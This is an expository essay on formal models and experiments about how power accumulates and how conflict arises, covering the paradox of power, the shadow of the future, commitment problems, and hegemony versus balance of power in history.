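Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024), in *Ruling the Roost*, tested whether having power helps people gain more of it. They had 456 students in Singapore play in groups of six for 30 rounds. Each round, the players held an election for a "chicken", which stood for a position of power and laid two eggs a round for five rounds. Players exchanged their eggs for money at the end. In one version of the game, candidates could promise their fresh eggs to the voter whose randomly drawn ballot decided the election, while in the other they couldn't promise anything.

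A player who wins often may simply be good at the game, but luck decided who won a tied election. When candidates could buy votes, the winner of a tie was 12.8 percentage points more likely than the loser to win later elections. Winning the first election, when nobody had a history yet, raised the chance of later wins by 15.8 points. Without vote-buying, the winner of a tie did 6.9 points worse afterwards, because voters tended to favour players with fewer chickens. A small lead therefore grew or shrank depending on whether players could spend it on the next election.

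| | With vote-buying | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens won by the top player in a group | 49.5% | 20.2% |
| Chickens won by the bottom player | 2.1% | 12.8% |

The game also enlarged small differences in how people played. Players didn't know one another's gender, and men and women won about equally often in the early rounds. When players could buy votes, the ratio of women's win rate to men's then fell by 1.3% a round, or 37.7% over the whole game.

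If every player had cared only about eggs and voters had always taken the largest offer, the winner of the first election would have won all the others without giving away any eggs. But a player held at least four of the five living chickens in only 40% of rounds, and these "lords" lasted about 10 rounds on average, compared with the 25 that theory predicted. They faced opponents in 87.7% of the elections they ran in and gave away 35% of their eggs. In about 70% of the cases where a lord lost power, voters chose someone else even though the lord had made the largest offer. Akerlof and colleagues consider opposition a better explanation than generosity, although they say the evidence can't fully separate the two.

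### Weaker rivals that fight harder

In the earlier contest, both agents staked everything. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) instead lets each side divide its resources between production and fighting. In the equations set out by Heley (2022), in a write-up with the same title, side *i* splits its resources *R*ᵢ into productive effort *E*ᵢ and fighting effort *F*ᵢ. All output goes into a common pool *I*, and the contest success function determines each side's share *p*ᵢ from the fighting efforts.

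In the simplest case, the pool is just *E*₁ + *E*₂. One more unit of fighting then costs side 1 its share of one unit of output, and gains it a slightly larger share of the pool. The two balance when

$$F_1 = m\,p_2\,I, \qquad F_2 = m\,p_1\,I.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *F*₁/*F*₂ = *p*₂/*p*₁. If side 1 fought harder than side 2, *F*₁/*F*₂ would be above 1 and *p*₂/*p*₁ below 1, so both sides must put the same amount into fighting. A side with 40 units then matches the fighting effort of a side with 60 and takes half of the pool. If the poorer side has too few units to match the richer side's effort, it puts everything into fighting. Here are the results for a 60:40 split.

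| Decisiveness *m* | Part of resources spent on fighting (richer, poorer) | Income (richer, poorer) | Richer side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42%, 63% | 25, 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 56%, 83% | 16.7, 16.7 | 50% |
| 4 | 67%, 100% | 10, 10 | 50% |
| 8 | 73%, 100% | 10.9, 5.5 | 67% |

This is the *paradox of power*, in which poorer or smaller contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle. The richer side's lead grows only if decisiveness is high enough. Starting from 60:40, decisiveness must exceed about 6.2 in this version of the model, compared with 1 when both sides had to stake everything. A larger initial lead doesn't necessarily protect the richer side. Starting from 80:20 with *m* = 1, it ends up with about 55% of the income.

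Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox.

The poorer side catches up only because the richer side loses more by fighting. At *m* = 1, the poorer side ends with 25, but it would have had 40 if both sides had kept their own output and not fought. The richer side loses 35. The result also assumes that all output is contested. If the richer side could protect part of its output, it would keep part of its lead however hard the other side fought.

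### Whether the leader or the laggard tries harder

A poorer agent may fight harder this year and still fall behind over ten years if the leader keeps investing more. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) treats power as an asset that rival families build up, gradually lose and pass on to the next generation. In each period, one family wins a prize, and each family's chance of winning depends on the differences in power between them. Building power quickly costs more per unit than building it slowly, so no family can open or close a gap all at once.

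In this model, a small increase in power raises a family's chance of winning, *p*, by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is one half, so families have the most reason to invest when they are evenly matched with all their rivals combined. If three families have chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 for the leader and 0.09 for each of the others. The leader has almost twice as much reason to invest, and its lead grows. Families far ahead or far behind lose motivation, which Papazyan calls the *discouragement effect*. Families that start close together push one another to keep investing, and none can pull ahead of the rest (the *Red Queen effect*). Depending on where it starts, a society can therefore move towards equality, dictatorship, or an oligarchy in which a few close rivals are far ahead of everyone else.

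Equality becomes fragile as the number of families grows. With a hundred equal families, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01 for each. If one family raised its chance to 10%, its *p*(1 − *p*) would rise to 0.09, giving it about nine times as much reason to invest as before and about ten times as much as its rivals. Papazyan proves that when nobody checks the competition from outside, equality stops being stable past some population size, and only dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies remain stable.

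Players in the model care only about their own period, and the results change if they are extremely patient. *Dynamic Models of Endogenous Political Power* studies bargaining in which a player's share today determines its power in later bargains, and finds that sufficiently farsighted players never let a dictatorship emerge if they didn't start with one. Instead, two players end up splitting everything equally and permanently, and the others get nothing.

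*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) models two firms whose efforts determine how far one is ahead. In the model, the market tends to move towards whatever situation gives the two firms the larger joint payoff, meaning their combined profit minus their combined cost of effort.

A firm that is slightly ahead has more at stake in the next step than its rival exactly when the two firms' combined profit is higher with one far ahead than with the two level. Suppose the next step will either bring the firms level or put the leader far in front. Level firms earn 3 each. If a leader far in front earns 10 and the laggard nothing, the leader has 7 to gain from winning this step and the laggard has 3, so the leader tries harder. If a leader far in front earns only 5, because customers still have other options, the leader has 2 to gain and the laggard still has 3, so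 the laggard tries harder.

Costs can reverse a lead's tendency to grow, because firms also move towards situations where they can work less hard, for instance because the race is over. Budd and colleagues found cases in which the laggard works harder even though every other effect favours the leader. This happens because the pattern of effort and the direction of the market reinforce each other.

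Learning by doing is another source of lasting leads. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) studied two firms whose costs fall as they sell more. They distinguished *increasing dominance*, where the leader is more likely to make the next sale, from a stronger version in which the leader's chance of making that sale grows with its lead. A sufficiently low or sufficiently high discount factor guarantees both, but one in between guarantees neither.

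Besides today's profit, a firm in this position has two reasons to cut its price. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (2016) describes them as an advantage-building motive, to gain experience, and an advantage-denying motive, to keep the rival from gaining it. Both firms can have both motives, so competition for an advantage can use up much of its value. Cabral and Riordan show that when the stronger form of increasing dominance holds, firms would be better off without any learning, although society benefits from it.

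They also constructed examples in which neither form of dominance holds, using firms that stop learning after two sales. A laggard can catch up when learning has such a limit. Suppose a firm's unit cost falls from 10 to 7 after its first sale and to 5 after its second, then stays there. A leader with two sales has a cost advantage of 5 over a newcomer, and a third sale doesn't widen it. The newcomer's first sale cuts the gap to 2, and its second closes it.

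## Why valuing the future can make conflict more likely

A firm that has fallen behind on the learning curve or a state that has been defeated can recover only if it survives. If one victory can remove a rival for good, the winner gets that round's prize and never has to compete with that rival again. Conflict is then an investment in which the agent accepts damage and risk now in return for an easier position later.

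When an agent can eliminate a rival, patience can make conflict more likely. In the folk theorem, patience can support cooperation because agents care about later punishment, but an eliminated rival can't punish anyone. The more an agent cares about later rounds, the more it gains by eliminating the rival.

Economists and political scientists developed this idea over about twenty years. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide their resources between arms and the things they value for their own sake, and decide whether to attack. His main results concern the conditions for peace, but McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, credit his model as the first dynamic one to link placing a higher value on the future to more conflict. They also point out that the states in the model can't compensate each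 other within a round, which is a separate reason to fight.

In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found that agents in their model waste more on conflict when they value the future more, their resources can grow faster, they start with more resources, or conflict is more effective. A richer and faster-growing world would therefore waste more on conflict. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) found that valuing the future has a similar effect in a model with a fixed number of rounds, where rivals correctly judge each other's strength.

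### Fighting to stop paying for arms

McBride and Skaperdas (2014) make the argument most clearly in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. Two agents compete in every round for a prize worth *Y*, which they can either divide or fight over. Either way, each spends *e* on arms every round, because its arms determine how good a deal it can get. A fight leaves only a fraction φ of that round's prize. The loser drops out forever, so the winner takes the full prize in every later round and stops buying arms.

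Suppose the rivals are equally strong and would split the prize equally. If they settle in every round, each gets

$$\frac{Y/2 - e}{1-\delta}.$$

If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning and expects

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\varphi Y + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,Y\right) - e.$$

The later prizes are worth the same in both cases, because half the prize for certain equals an even chance of the whole prize on average. Fighting costs each agent an average of (1−φ)*Y*/2 now and saves it *e* in every later round, which is worth *e*δ/(1−δ) today. Fighting is therefore better when

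$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} > \frac{(1-\varphi)Y}{2e}.$$

McBride and Skaperdas write the same condition as a threshold for the discount factor. When both sides spend *e*, the agents fight if δ > *Y*(1−φ)/(2*e* + *Y*(1−φ)). If fighting and settling have equal payoffs, the model assumes that the agents settle.

Suppose two sides compete for a prize of 100, arms cost each side 10 per round, and a fight destroys 20% of the prize. Together, they lose 20 once if they fight, or 20 in every later round if they stay armed. The discounted losses are equal at δ = 0.5, which is coincidentally also the threshold for cooperation in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma.

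| Discount factor δ | Value of settling forever | Value of fighting now | Smallest share of the prize each side would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57.1 | 51.4 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 180 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 480 | 58 |

More bargaining doesn't help, as the last column shows. At δ = 0.9, each side would need at least 58 of every 100 for settling to be as good as fighting, so no division can satisfy both. Even if one side could borrow freely, it couldn't buy off the other, because the two together lose more by staying armed than by fighting.

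The threshold is also the same for unequal rivals if their combined spending on arms is unchanged. A side with an 80% chance of winning would demand a larger share in a settlement, but the pair would start to prefer fighting at the same δ.

These calculations hold spending on arms fixed. In an appendix, McBride and Skaperdas let each side choose how much to spend, with its chance of winning given by the ratio formula at a decisiveness *m* of at most 1. Each side then spends

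$$e = \frac{m}{4}\cdot\frac{\varphi(1-\delta)+\delta}{1-\delta}\,Y.$$

More patient agents spend more on arms because the winner's later prizes are worth more to them. Higher spending makes armed peace more expensive, which gives them another reason to fight. In the example, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.26 when *m* = 1, and rises to about 0.62 when *m* = 0.1. At δ = 0.9 and *m* = 1, each side would spend 245 on arms for a prize worth 100 a round, which makes sense only if it has to spend that amount just once. The model puts no limit on what the agents can afford, so for very patient agents its predictions are more reliable about the direction of effects than about their size.

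Both agents in this model want only the prize and don't value power for its own sake. If they are patient enough, both still choose the fight that leaves one of them with everything, so their situation makes them power-prioritising agents. If they are equally strong, chance determines which one survives.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The two agents would do better if neither bought arms. At δ = 0.9, an equal split without arms is worth 500 to each, compared with 480 from fighting. But an agent that secretly armed while the other didn't would be certain to win. It would get 80 at once and 100 in every later round, worth 980 in total before the cost of its arms, and the other would have no later round in which to retaliate. Each agent therefore has to keep arming, even if both would like to stop.

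This is a *commitment problem*, in which the parties can see an agreement that both prefer to fighting, but at least one of them can't be trusted to keep it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) used this idea to explain why states fight at all. War destroys resources, so some division should usually leave both sides better off than fighting. In 1995, James Fearon had suggested three reasons why states might still fail to agree on one: they may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, the thing they want may be impossible to divide, or they may be unable to commit to the agreement.

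Powell argued that indivisible prizes are another commitment problem. Suppose two states want a territory that only one can hold, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. They could toss a coin instead, which would give each the same chance of getting the territory without the damage of a war. But the loser of the toss could refuse to hand over the territory.

Powell also set out when a shift in power causes war between states that know everything about each other. Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2. To keep the peace, state 1 has to offer state 2 at least as much as it could get by fighting today. State 1 can give up the whole of today's prize, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in future than it could then take by force. War follows if even its best credible offer is too small, which happens when

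$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - \left[M_1(t) + M_2(t)\right].$$

Here *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are what each state can secure by fighting in round *t*, and *B* is the value of everything to be divided from then on. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting now.

Suppose a prize is worth 1 per round and a war permanently destroys a fifth of it. The rising state's chance of winning a war is 30% today and will be 70% from the next round on. If the declining state fights today, it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per round. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize today and 0.44 in each later round, because the rising state can then demand 0.56. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, fighting is worth a total of 5.6 and waiting is worth at most 4.96. War becomes unavoidable once δ exceeds about 0.79. If the states are extremely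 patient, any shift of more than 25 percentage points causes a war in this example.

The rivals in McBride and Skaperdas's model fight even though neither is rising or declining in power. Powell treated this kind of conflict as a distinct mechanism, in which a state compares the cost of deterring a threat forever with the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. His account of shifting power also covers first-strike advantages. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain it, a state that forgoes a first strike lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large, sudden shift in power.

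These arguments matter most for conflicts that are hard to explain by misjudgment. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and Fearon argued that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve. Powell also points to Britain in 1939, where the government became less willing to accommodate Hitler because his occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia made it more certain about his aims.

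McBride and Skaperdas interpret the end of the Second World War similarly. They argue that the United States didn't accept the advantageous peace Japan was seeking because the Allies wanted to rule out any chance of a comeback. They see the same incentive in lawsuits, where a company may pay for a trial because settling out of court could attract more people hoping for a settlement and winning could deter them. These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the fact and can't show how much the value of the future affected anyone's decision. Historians would need to know how patient the leaders were, and Tingley notes in *The Dark Side of the Future* that several scholars have found this very difficult to measure.

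### Two experiments

Laboratory researchers can control the value of the future by setting the chance that a game continues. McBride and Skaperdas had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play in pairs for a prize of 100 points per round. Arms cost each player 30 points, and a fight destroyed 30 points of the first prize, so the threshold was one third. Each player chose once per match between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, they shared the prize equally in every round. If either chose to flip, a random draw gave one of them all the later prizes and the other nothing. The instructions used neutral words and didn't mention war.

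| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Choices to flip | Matches that ended in a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players chose conflict more than twice as often when the game could continue past one round. Increasing the chance of another round from 0.5 to 0.75 raised the expected gain from conflict from 15 points to 75, but made almost no difference to how often players chose it. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that differences in players' willingness to take risks may explain part of this pattern. Players also chose conflict about a quarter of the time in the one-round game, even though it earned less. Of the 72 players, 39 chose conflict more often in both of the games that could continue than in the one-round game, five never chose it, and three always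 did.

This is good evidence that people respond to the incentive. But the players couldn't negotiate, stop buying arms or retaliate after losing, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would find a solution.

Tingley gave players more room to bargain in an experiment that used Fearon's model of a declining power. Thirty-six students played at a continuation probability of 0.3 and another 36 at 0.7. Player A proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and player B could accept or reject. A rejection cost each player 0.2 and led to a lottery for the whole prize in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% from the second round on, so B had reason to worry about waiting.

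In this model, B should reject every first offer if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2,$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and *c* is B's cost of fighting. With Tingley's numbers, the threshold is again 0.5. At δ = 0.7, rejecting the first offer is worth about 2.13 to B. Even if A offered the entire first prize, accepting would be worth only 1.56, because B would be in a weak position from then on. At δ = 0.3, A can avoid a fight by offering about 0.73 of the first prize.

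Players went through the experiment twice and met every other player once each time. The table gives the share of first-round offers that B rejected.

| Offers | Continuation probability 0.3 | Continuation probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, both times through | 53% | 58% |
| All offers, second time | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second time | 35% | 61% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, and the one in the second row is only weak evidence (*p* = 0.08 in a one-sided test). The difference in the third row is much clearer and is also the fairest test, because a player who rejects a poor offer may think it is too low. At the lower continuation probability, A offered an average of 0.56 the first time and 0.63 the second, both below the 0.73 that the model predicts.

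Tingley thinks players were learning the logic of the game, since they moved closer to the predictions with experience. He also compared students in a game theory course before and after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject the first offer, but the margin of error included zero. There was no sign that the lecture, which covered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, made students more peaceful in this game.

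### What happens when the assumptions change

McBride and Skaperdas name two conditions for their result: the sides can't make enforceable long-term agreements about arms, and a fight changes their future positions in a way that a settlement doesn't. Their simple model uses an extreme form of the second condition, in which the loser of a fight is removed completely.

Suppose instead that the loser survives, and the winner has to keep spending 10 per round to guard against its return. Victory then saves only half of what the pair used to spend on arms. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If total spending on arms stays the same after the war, fighting saves nothing and settlement is better at any discount factor. A third rival can also reduce the savings, since the winner must still arm against it. McBride and Skaperdas report that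 the main result also holds without a single decisive battle, in an earlier model of theirs where a side drops out only after losing a series of smaller fights.

A loser that survives may also be able to punish the winner, so the threats behind the folk theorem could work again. McBride and Skaperdas accept that disarmament and conflict could then both be equilibria over some range of discount factors. They think conflict is the better prediction, because it requires simpler strategies and players would often want to renegotiate the punishments that support disarmament. Neither experiment tests this judgment about which equilibrium people would choose, since losers in both had no way to come back.

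Leventoğlu and Slantchev object to commitment explanations more generally. If states fight because they can't trust each other's promises, it is unclear why a war would solve the problem unless it destroys one side. Many wars end with both sides intact and still unable to make binding promises, so a complete explanation would also have to account for why they stop fighting.

Enforceable agreements remove the reason to fight even if the rivals are extremely patient. If an outside authority could cap arms at 5 per side in the first example, the threshold would rise to about 0.67. If it could ban arms entirely, fighting would only destroy part of the prize. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that enforcement may require independent courts or other third parties, which are expensive and slow to build. Patient agents also have more reason to invest in such institutions, so valuing the future can support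 peace where institutions are possible and conflict where they aren't. Tingley cites Chadefaux (2009), who found that rivals can also escape the problem if they can bargain over the distribution of power.

Making the fight more destructive has a limited effect because the model includes damage to only one round's prize. The threshold would be about 0.71 if a fight destroyed half of that prize and 0.83 if it destroyed all of it, so sufficiently patient agents would fight even then.

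Lasting damage makes a much larger difference. If every later prize were also worth only 80, the pair would lose 20 per round from the war and save 20 per round on arms, starting one round later. They would then settle at any discount factor below 1. In general, with lasting damage, fighting pays only if

$$\delta \times 2e > (1-\varphi)Y,$$

so the war has to take less from each round than the arms did.

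McBride and Skaperdas put average military spending in 2007 at around 2.5% of GDP. If that were the full cost of armed peace and all output were at stake, no amount of patience would justify a war that permanently reduced output by more than 2.5%. The calculation also leaves out deaths, and it assumes that an even chance of taking everything fully offsets an even chance of being eliminated. An agent that cares more about surviving than about doubling its share would settle at discount factors where the model predicts war.

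## Hegemony or balance of power in the long run

In McBride and Skaperdas's model, rivals fight once and the loser never returns. Real states often survive defeat, and conquered peoples sometimes win back their independence. Where defeated groups can recover, no victory is final, so it makes more sense to ask how much time a system of rivals spends under each distribution of power over a very long series of conflicts. Two such distributions are *hegemony*, in which one group holds all or nearly all the resources, and *balance of power*, in which groups hold similar enough amounts that none can overcome the rest.

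### Rare shocks and long-run averages

Suppose a system has two states, A and B, and only bad luck can move it from one to the other. Leaving B takes one unlucky event, which has a small probability ε in each round. Leaving A takes two unlucky events in the same round, which has a probability of ε². If ε is 0.01, the system stays in B for 100 rounds at a time on average and in A for 10,000, so it spends about 99% of its time in A. If ε is 0.001, it spends 99.9% of its time there. As ε gets smaller, A's share of the time approaches 100%, although the system never stops moving between the two.

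The exponent of ε is the *resistance* of a transition, a measure of how unlikely it is. Here it is 1 for leaving B and 2 for leaving A. A state is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the system spends in it doesn't shrink to zero as ε approaches zero, which is true only of A. Foster and Young introduced the idea in 1990. In a system with many states, researchers find, for each state, the set of routes to it from all the others that has the lowest total resistance. The states with the lowest totals are stochastically stable.

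The method identifies where a system spends its time in the very long run, but a system can take a long time to get there. If a round is a year and ε is 0.001, a system that starts in B stays there for a thousand years on average.

### Why the strongest states tax too much

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, applied this method to societies that fight over land. They first had to explain why a society would build up military power when invasions are rare and officials could spend the taxes on themselves. In their model, officials prefer jewellery to swords, but need swords to collect the taxes that pay for the jewellery. The swords are also useful in war, so a state can expand even if its officials care only about revenue.

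How much power officials build depends on *exclusivity*, χ, which measures how far institutions let them use force to collect taxes. When χ = 0, people can avoid taxes through endless court appeals, and when χ = 1, tax collectors can take what they want at gunpoint. The tax rate is the product of exclusivity, state power and the effectiveness of the tax system, and producers work less as the rate rises. The table applies the simplest version of the model to a made-up economy in which state power is useful only for collecting taxes.

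| Exclusivity χ | State power | Tax rate | Output | Producers' net gain | Officials' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

In the first row, a unit of power brings in too little tax to be worth its cost, so officials build none. In the last row, officials face so few restraints that they can collect more tax with less power. The society in the middle row is the strongest. If wars decide which institutions survive, they favour that society, even though producers and officials together would have more under the institutions in the first row. The long-run winner is therefore more extractive than is good for its people, but less extractive than its officials would like. Levine and Modica prove that the strongest institutions can also be the best only if people benefit enough from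 state power in other ways, such as public order.

### Why weak outsiders lead to hegemony

Suppose two societies compete for ten units of land, and at most one unit changes hands in each round. The stronger society would have a total power of 3 if it held all the land, and the weaker one would have 2. While both hold land, each is equally likely to lose a unit. Outsiders are forces that oppose the emergence of a hegemon and that geography protects from conquest. Once one society holds all the land, its resistance to losing the first unit is its total power minus the strength of the outsiders, or zero if the outsiders are stronger. With ε = 0.01, the two societies divide the time as follows.

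| Strength of outsiders | Stronger society holds all | Weaker society holds all | Land divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% |

In this example, the stronger society has no advantage while the land is divided. It dominates the first two rows only because it is harder to dislodge once it holds all the land. Levine and Modica's general model allows any finite number of societies and lets stronger ones do better in every conflict, but the conclusion is similar. If at least one society could resist disruption as a hegemon, the system eventually spends almost all its time under the hegemonies with the most state power. If none could, every distribution of power keeps recurring, and efficient institutions survive alongside extractive ones. An earlier version of the paper, in which Levine and Modica measured strength by the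 ratio of the two sides' forces, also predicts hegemony only when outsiders are weak.

Diversity is also favoured when the tax system is ineffective, because officials then have little reason to build power, and when power from a large territory is difficult to combine. Nomadic foragers meet both conditions. Their wealth is hard to tax because they carry it with them, and a large army would starve without stored food. This may explain why hegemonies arose among farmers and not among foragers.

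Levine and Modica found that, under mild conditions, societies that build power but fight only in defence have little success in the long run.

### How hegemonies fall

Even the hegemon in the first row occasionally loses a unit of land. Each side is then equally likely to lose the next unit, so the hegemon defeats nine rebellions in ten but loses all its land in the other. Levine and Modica show that when ε is small, the successful challenger is almost always a *fanatic band*, their term for a group whose members temporarily ignore their own comfort. In the tax example, the strongest ordinary society builds 0.10 units of power per unit of land. A band that spent everything it could on fighting would build 1, the maximum the model allows.

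Fanaticism doesn't last. Alexander the Great's army conquered Persia, but his successors soon preferred luxury to life on the march, and the empire broke up. The Mongols brought down the Caliphate, but their empire was also short-lived. Levine and Modica add the Yellow Turbans, who expected an apocalypse to turn the sky yellow and whose rebellion began the fall of the later Han dynasty in China. These examples fit the theory, but they are all cases in which a hegemony fell, so they can't show how many fanatical movements achieved nothing.

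A fanatic band behaves like a power-maximiser for as long as it lasts. In this model, such groups are good at ending a hegemony but bad at keeping one, because their members eventually go back to using what they have won for purposes other than gaining power.

### Who starts the wars

Levine and Modica's results depend on who wins conflicts. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024), in *Conflict Initiation Function Shapes the Evolution of Persistent Outcomes in Group Conflict*, looked instead at who starts them. In each round of their model, two groups are paired at random, and one may attack the other. The *conflict initiation function* gives the probability of an attack based on how much each group holds. A separate contest success function determines the outcome of the attack.

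With two groups and two units of resources, either one group has both units, which is a hegemony, or each has one, which is a balance of power. The resistance to a group starting a war is *r*(own units, rival's units). A hegemon never attacks, because it has nothing to gain, so a hegemony can end only if the group with no units attacks, which has resistance *r*(0, 2). A balance can end only if one group attacks its equal, which has resistance *r*(1, 1).

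If relatively stronger groups attack more readily, *r*(0, 2) is larger than *r*(1, 1). Leaving hegemony is then rarer than leaving balance, so only hegemony is stochastically stable. If weaker groups attack more readily, *r*(0, 2) is smaller, and only balance is stochastically stable. Bilancini and colleagues prove that both results hold for any number of groups. If strength does not affect the probability of an attack, every distribution of power is stochastically stable.

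The next table gives a numerical example of this case. A war between equals has a 50% chance of moving a unit, and an attack by the group with nothing has a 10% chance of winning back a unit. The more reluctant side has a resistance of 2 and the readier side has 1, except in the middle row, where both have 1.

| Who attacks more readily | Time in hegemony at ε = 0.01 | Time in hegemony at ε = 0.001 |
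|---|---|---|
| Stronger groups | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Neither | 91% | 91% |
| Weaker groups | 9% | 1% |

Stochastically stable states needn't be equally common. In the middle row, hegemony and balance are both stochastically stable, but the system spends ten times as long in hegemony as in balance because revolts usually fail.

Bilancini and colleagues conclude that the contest success function can at most affect how quickly the system reaches its long-run outcome. This is true if the outcome means the set of stochastically stable states, but it can mislead when wars are uncommon rather than vanishingly rare. Suppose the group with nothing wins back a unit in only one attack in a thousand. At ε = 0.01, the system then spends 91% of its time in hegemony, even though the weak attack more readily. Balance prevails only when ε is below 0.001.

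The model also doesn't explain why a group attacks. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that the weak may attack more because they have little to lose, because they envy the strong, or because military technology makes fighting a better investment for them than production. The last reason resembles Hirshleifer's paradox of power. An uneven barrier can also lead weaker groups to attack more. The English Channel let England challenge stronger rivals on the continent, but it didn't protect England's possessions there, and England eventually lost them. Stronger groups may attack more because they expect to win, or because their leaders want a war to help them stay in office.

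The chances of winning influence who attacks, so the two are hard to separate in practice. However, a third party can affect the chances of winning without changing who attacks. In Anatolia in the early first century BCE, the small kingdoms between Rome and Pontus fought often, but diplomatic intervention by the two large powers kept the wars from changing much.

### If a defeated group cannot come back

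Balance can return in this model only because a group with nothing always has some chance of winning a unit back. Bilancini and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that a conquered people may revolt even when the invader controls all their resources. They accept that it is less reasonable if the winner can annihilate the loser. The assumption holds under Hirshleifer's difference formula for contests but not under the standard ratio formula.

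If a winner can permanently eliminate a group, the first decisive war in the two-group example leads to permanent hegemony, no matter which group tends to start wars. When weaker groups attack more readily and ε is 0.01, a balance between equals would last 20,000 rounds on average, but it would never return after breaking down. With more groups, successive eliminations would also end in hegemony. The conflict initiation function would determine only how long diversity lasts. Permanent elimination also gives groups more reason to pursue hegemony, as in McBride and Skaperdas's model.

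### What history shows

Levine and Modica counted the years that several regions spent under a single ruling state. They found hegemony in China for 72% of the 2,234 years from 221 BCE, with five interruptions, in Egypt for 87% of the 1,617 years from 2686 BCE, and in Persia for 84% of the 1,201 years from 550 BCE. The main exceptions are India and continental Europe after the fall of the western Roman Empire, where hegemony was brief.

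These percentages probably overstate the long-run average, because each count starts in the first year of a hegemony and stops either at the end of one or while one still exists. The Chinese count, for example, starts with unification in 221 BCE and leaves out the earlier centuries of war between rival states.

Levine and Modica explain the exceptions by the strength of outsiders, which they measure by population. Scandinavia had about 5% of continental Europe's population, England had about 8%, and Central Asia had about 5% of India's, while Mongolia had less than 0.5% of China's. These figures fit the model, but population is a poor measure of military strength. The Mongols conquered China despite their small numbers, and Levine and Modica count the Mongol Yuan dynasty among China's hegemonies.

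Scholars of international relations have traditionally expected a balance of power rather than hegemony. According to *systemic balance-of-power theory*, when one of many states threatens to dominate, the others stop it by acting together or building up their own strength. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known advocate, claimed that hegemony had led to balance in every century we know about. But the theory's evidence came mainly from modern Europe.

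*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests the theory elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the project's eight case studies at book length. They cover seven state systems: Rome (the subject of two studies), the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

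These cases repeatedly ended in hegemony. Kaufman and colleagues considered this enough to reject the theory's prediction about outcomes, but they also examined whether states had tried and failed to prevent hegemony. In this test, states count as balancing only if they aim to check a potential hegemon of the whole system by forming alliances, arming themselves, or copying its methods. Allying with the strongest state against a local enemy counts as the opposite of balancing. Such alliances help explain how a hegemon can rise while its rivals are still focused on one another.

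Kaufman and colleagues use a weaker definition of hegemony than the formal models do. They classify a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, even if strong neighbours remain. The Roman Empire qualifies despite the Parthian Empire on its border. Their case studies therefore support the claim that one state often becomes much more powerful than the others, but not the stronger claim that it ends up with everything.

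Balance-of-power theorists could reply by limiting the theory to certain conditions, such as the presence or absence of powers across the sea. Kaufman and colleagues answer that their test bears on both kinds of theory, because most of the systems they studied were contiguous most of the time. Theorists could also reply that states do try to balance, but other forces can overwhelm their efforts. The political scientist Daniel Nexon discussed this position in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books. As he summarised it in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the strong version of the theory can't survive the evidence. A weak version may, but only by separating Waltz's account of how states behave from his prediction about the outcome. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2009) also responded to the project in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory*, which appeared in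 the same journal as the test.

Europe remains the clearest case of lasting balance. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that new powers from the edges of the system, especially Russia and the United States, repeatedly preserved that balance. His explanation is similar to Levine and Modica's, since both depend on powers that a would-be hegemon can't easily reach. To test Bilancini and colleagues' explanation, historians would also have to record which side started each war. Bilancini and colleagues give historical examples but no such record.

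### The polarity problem

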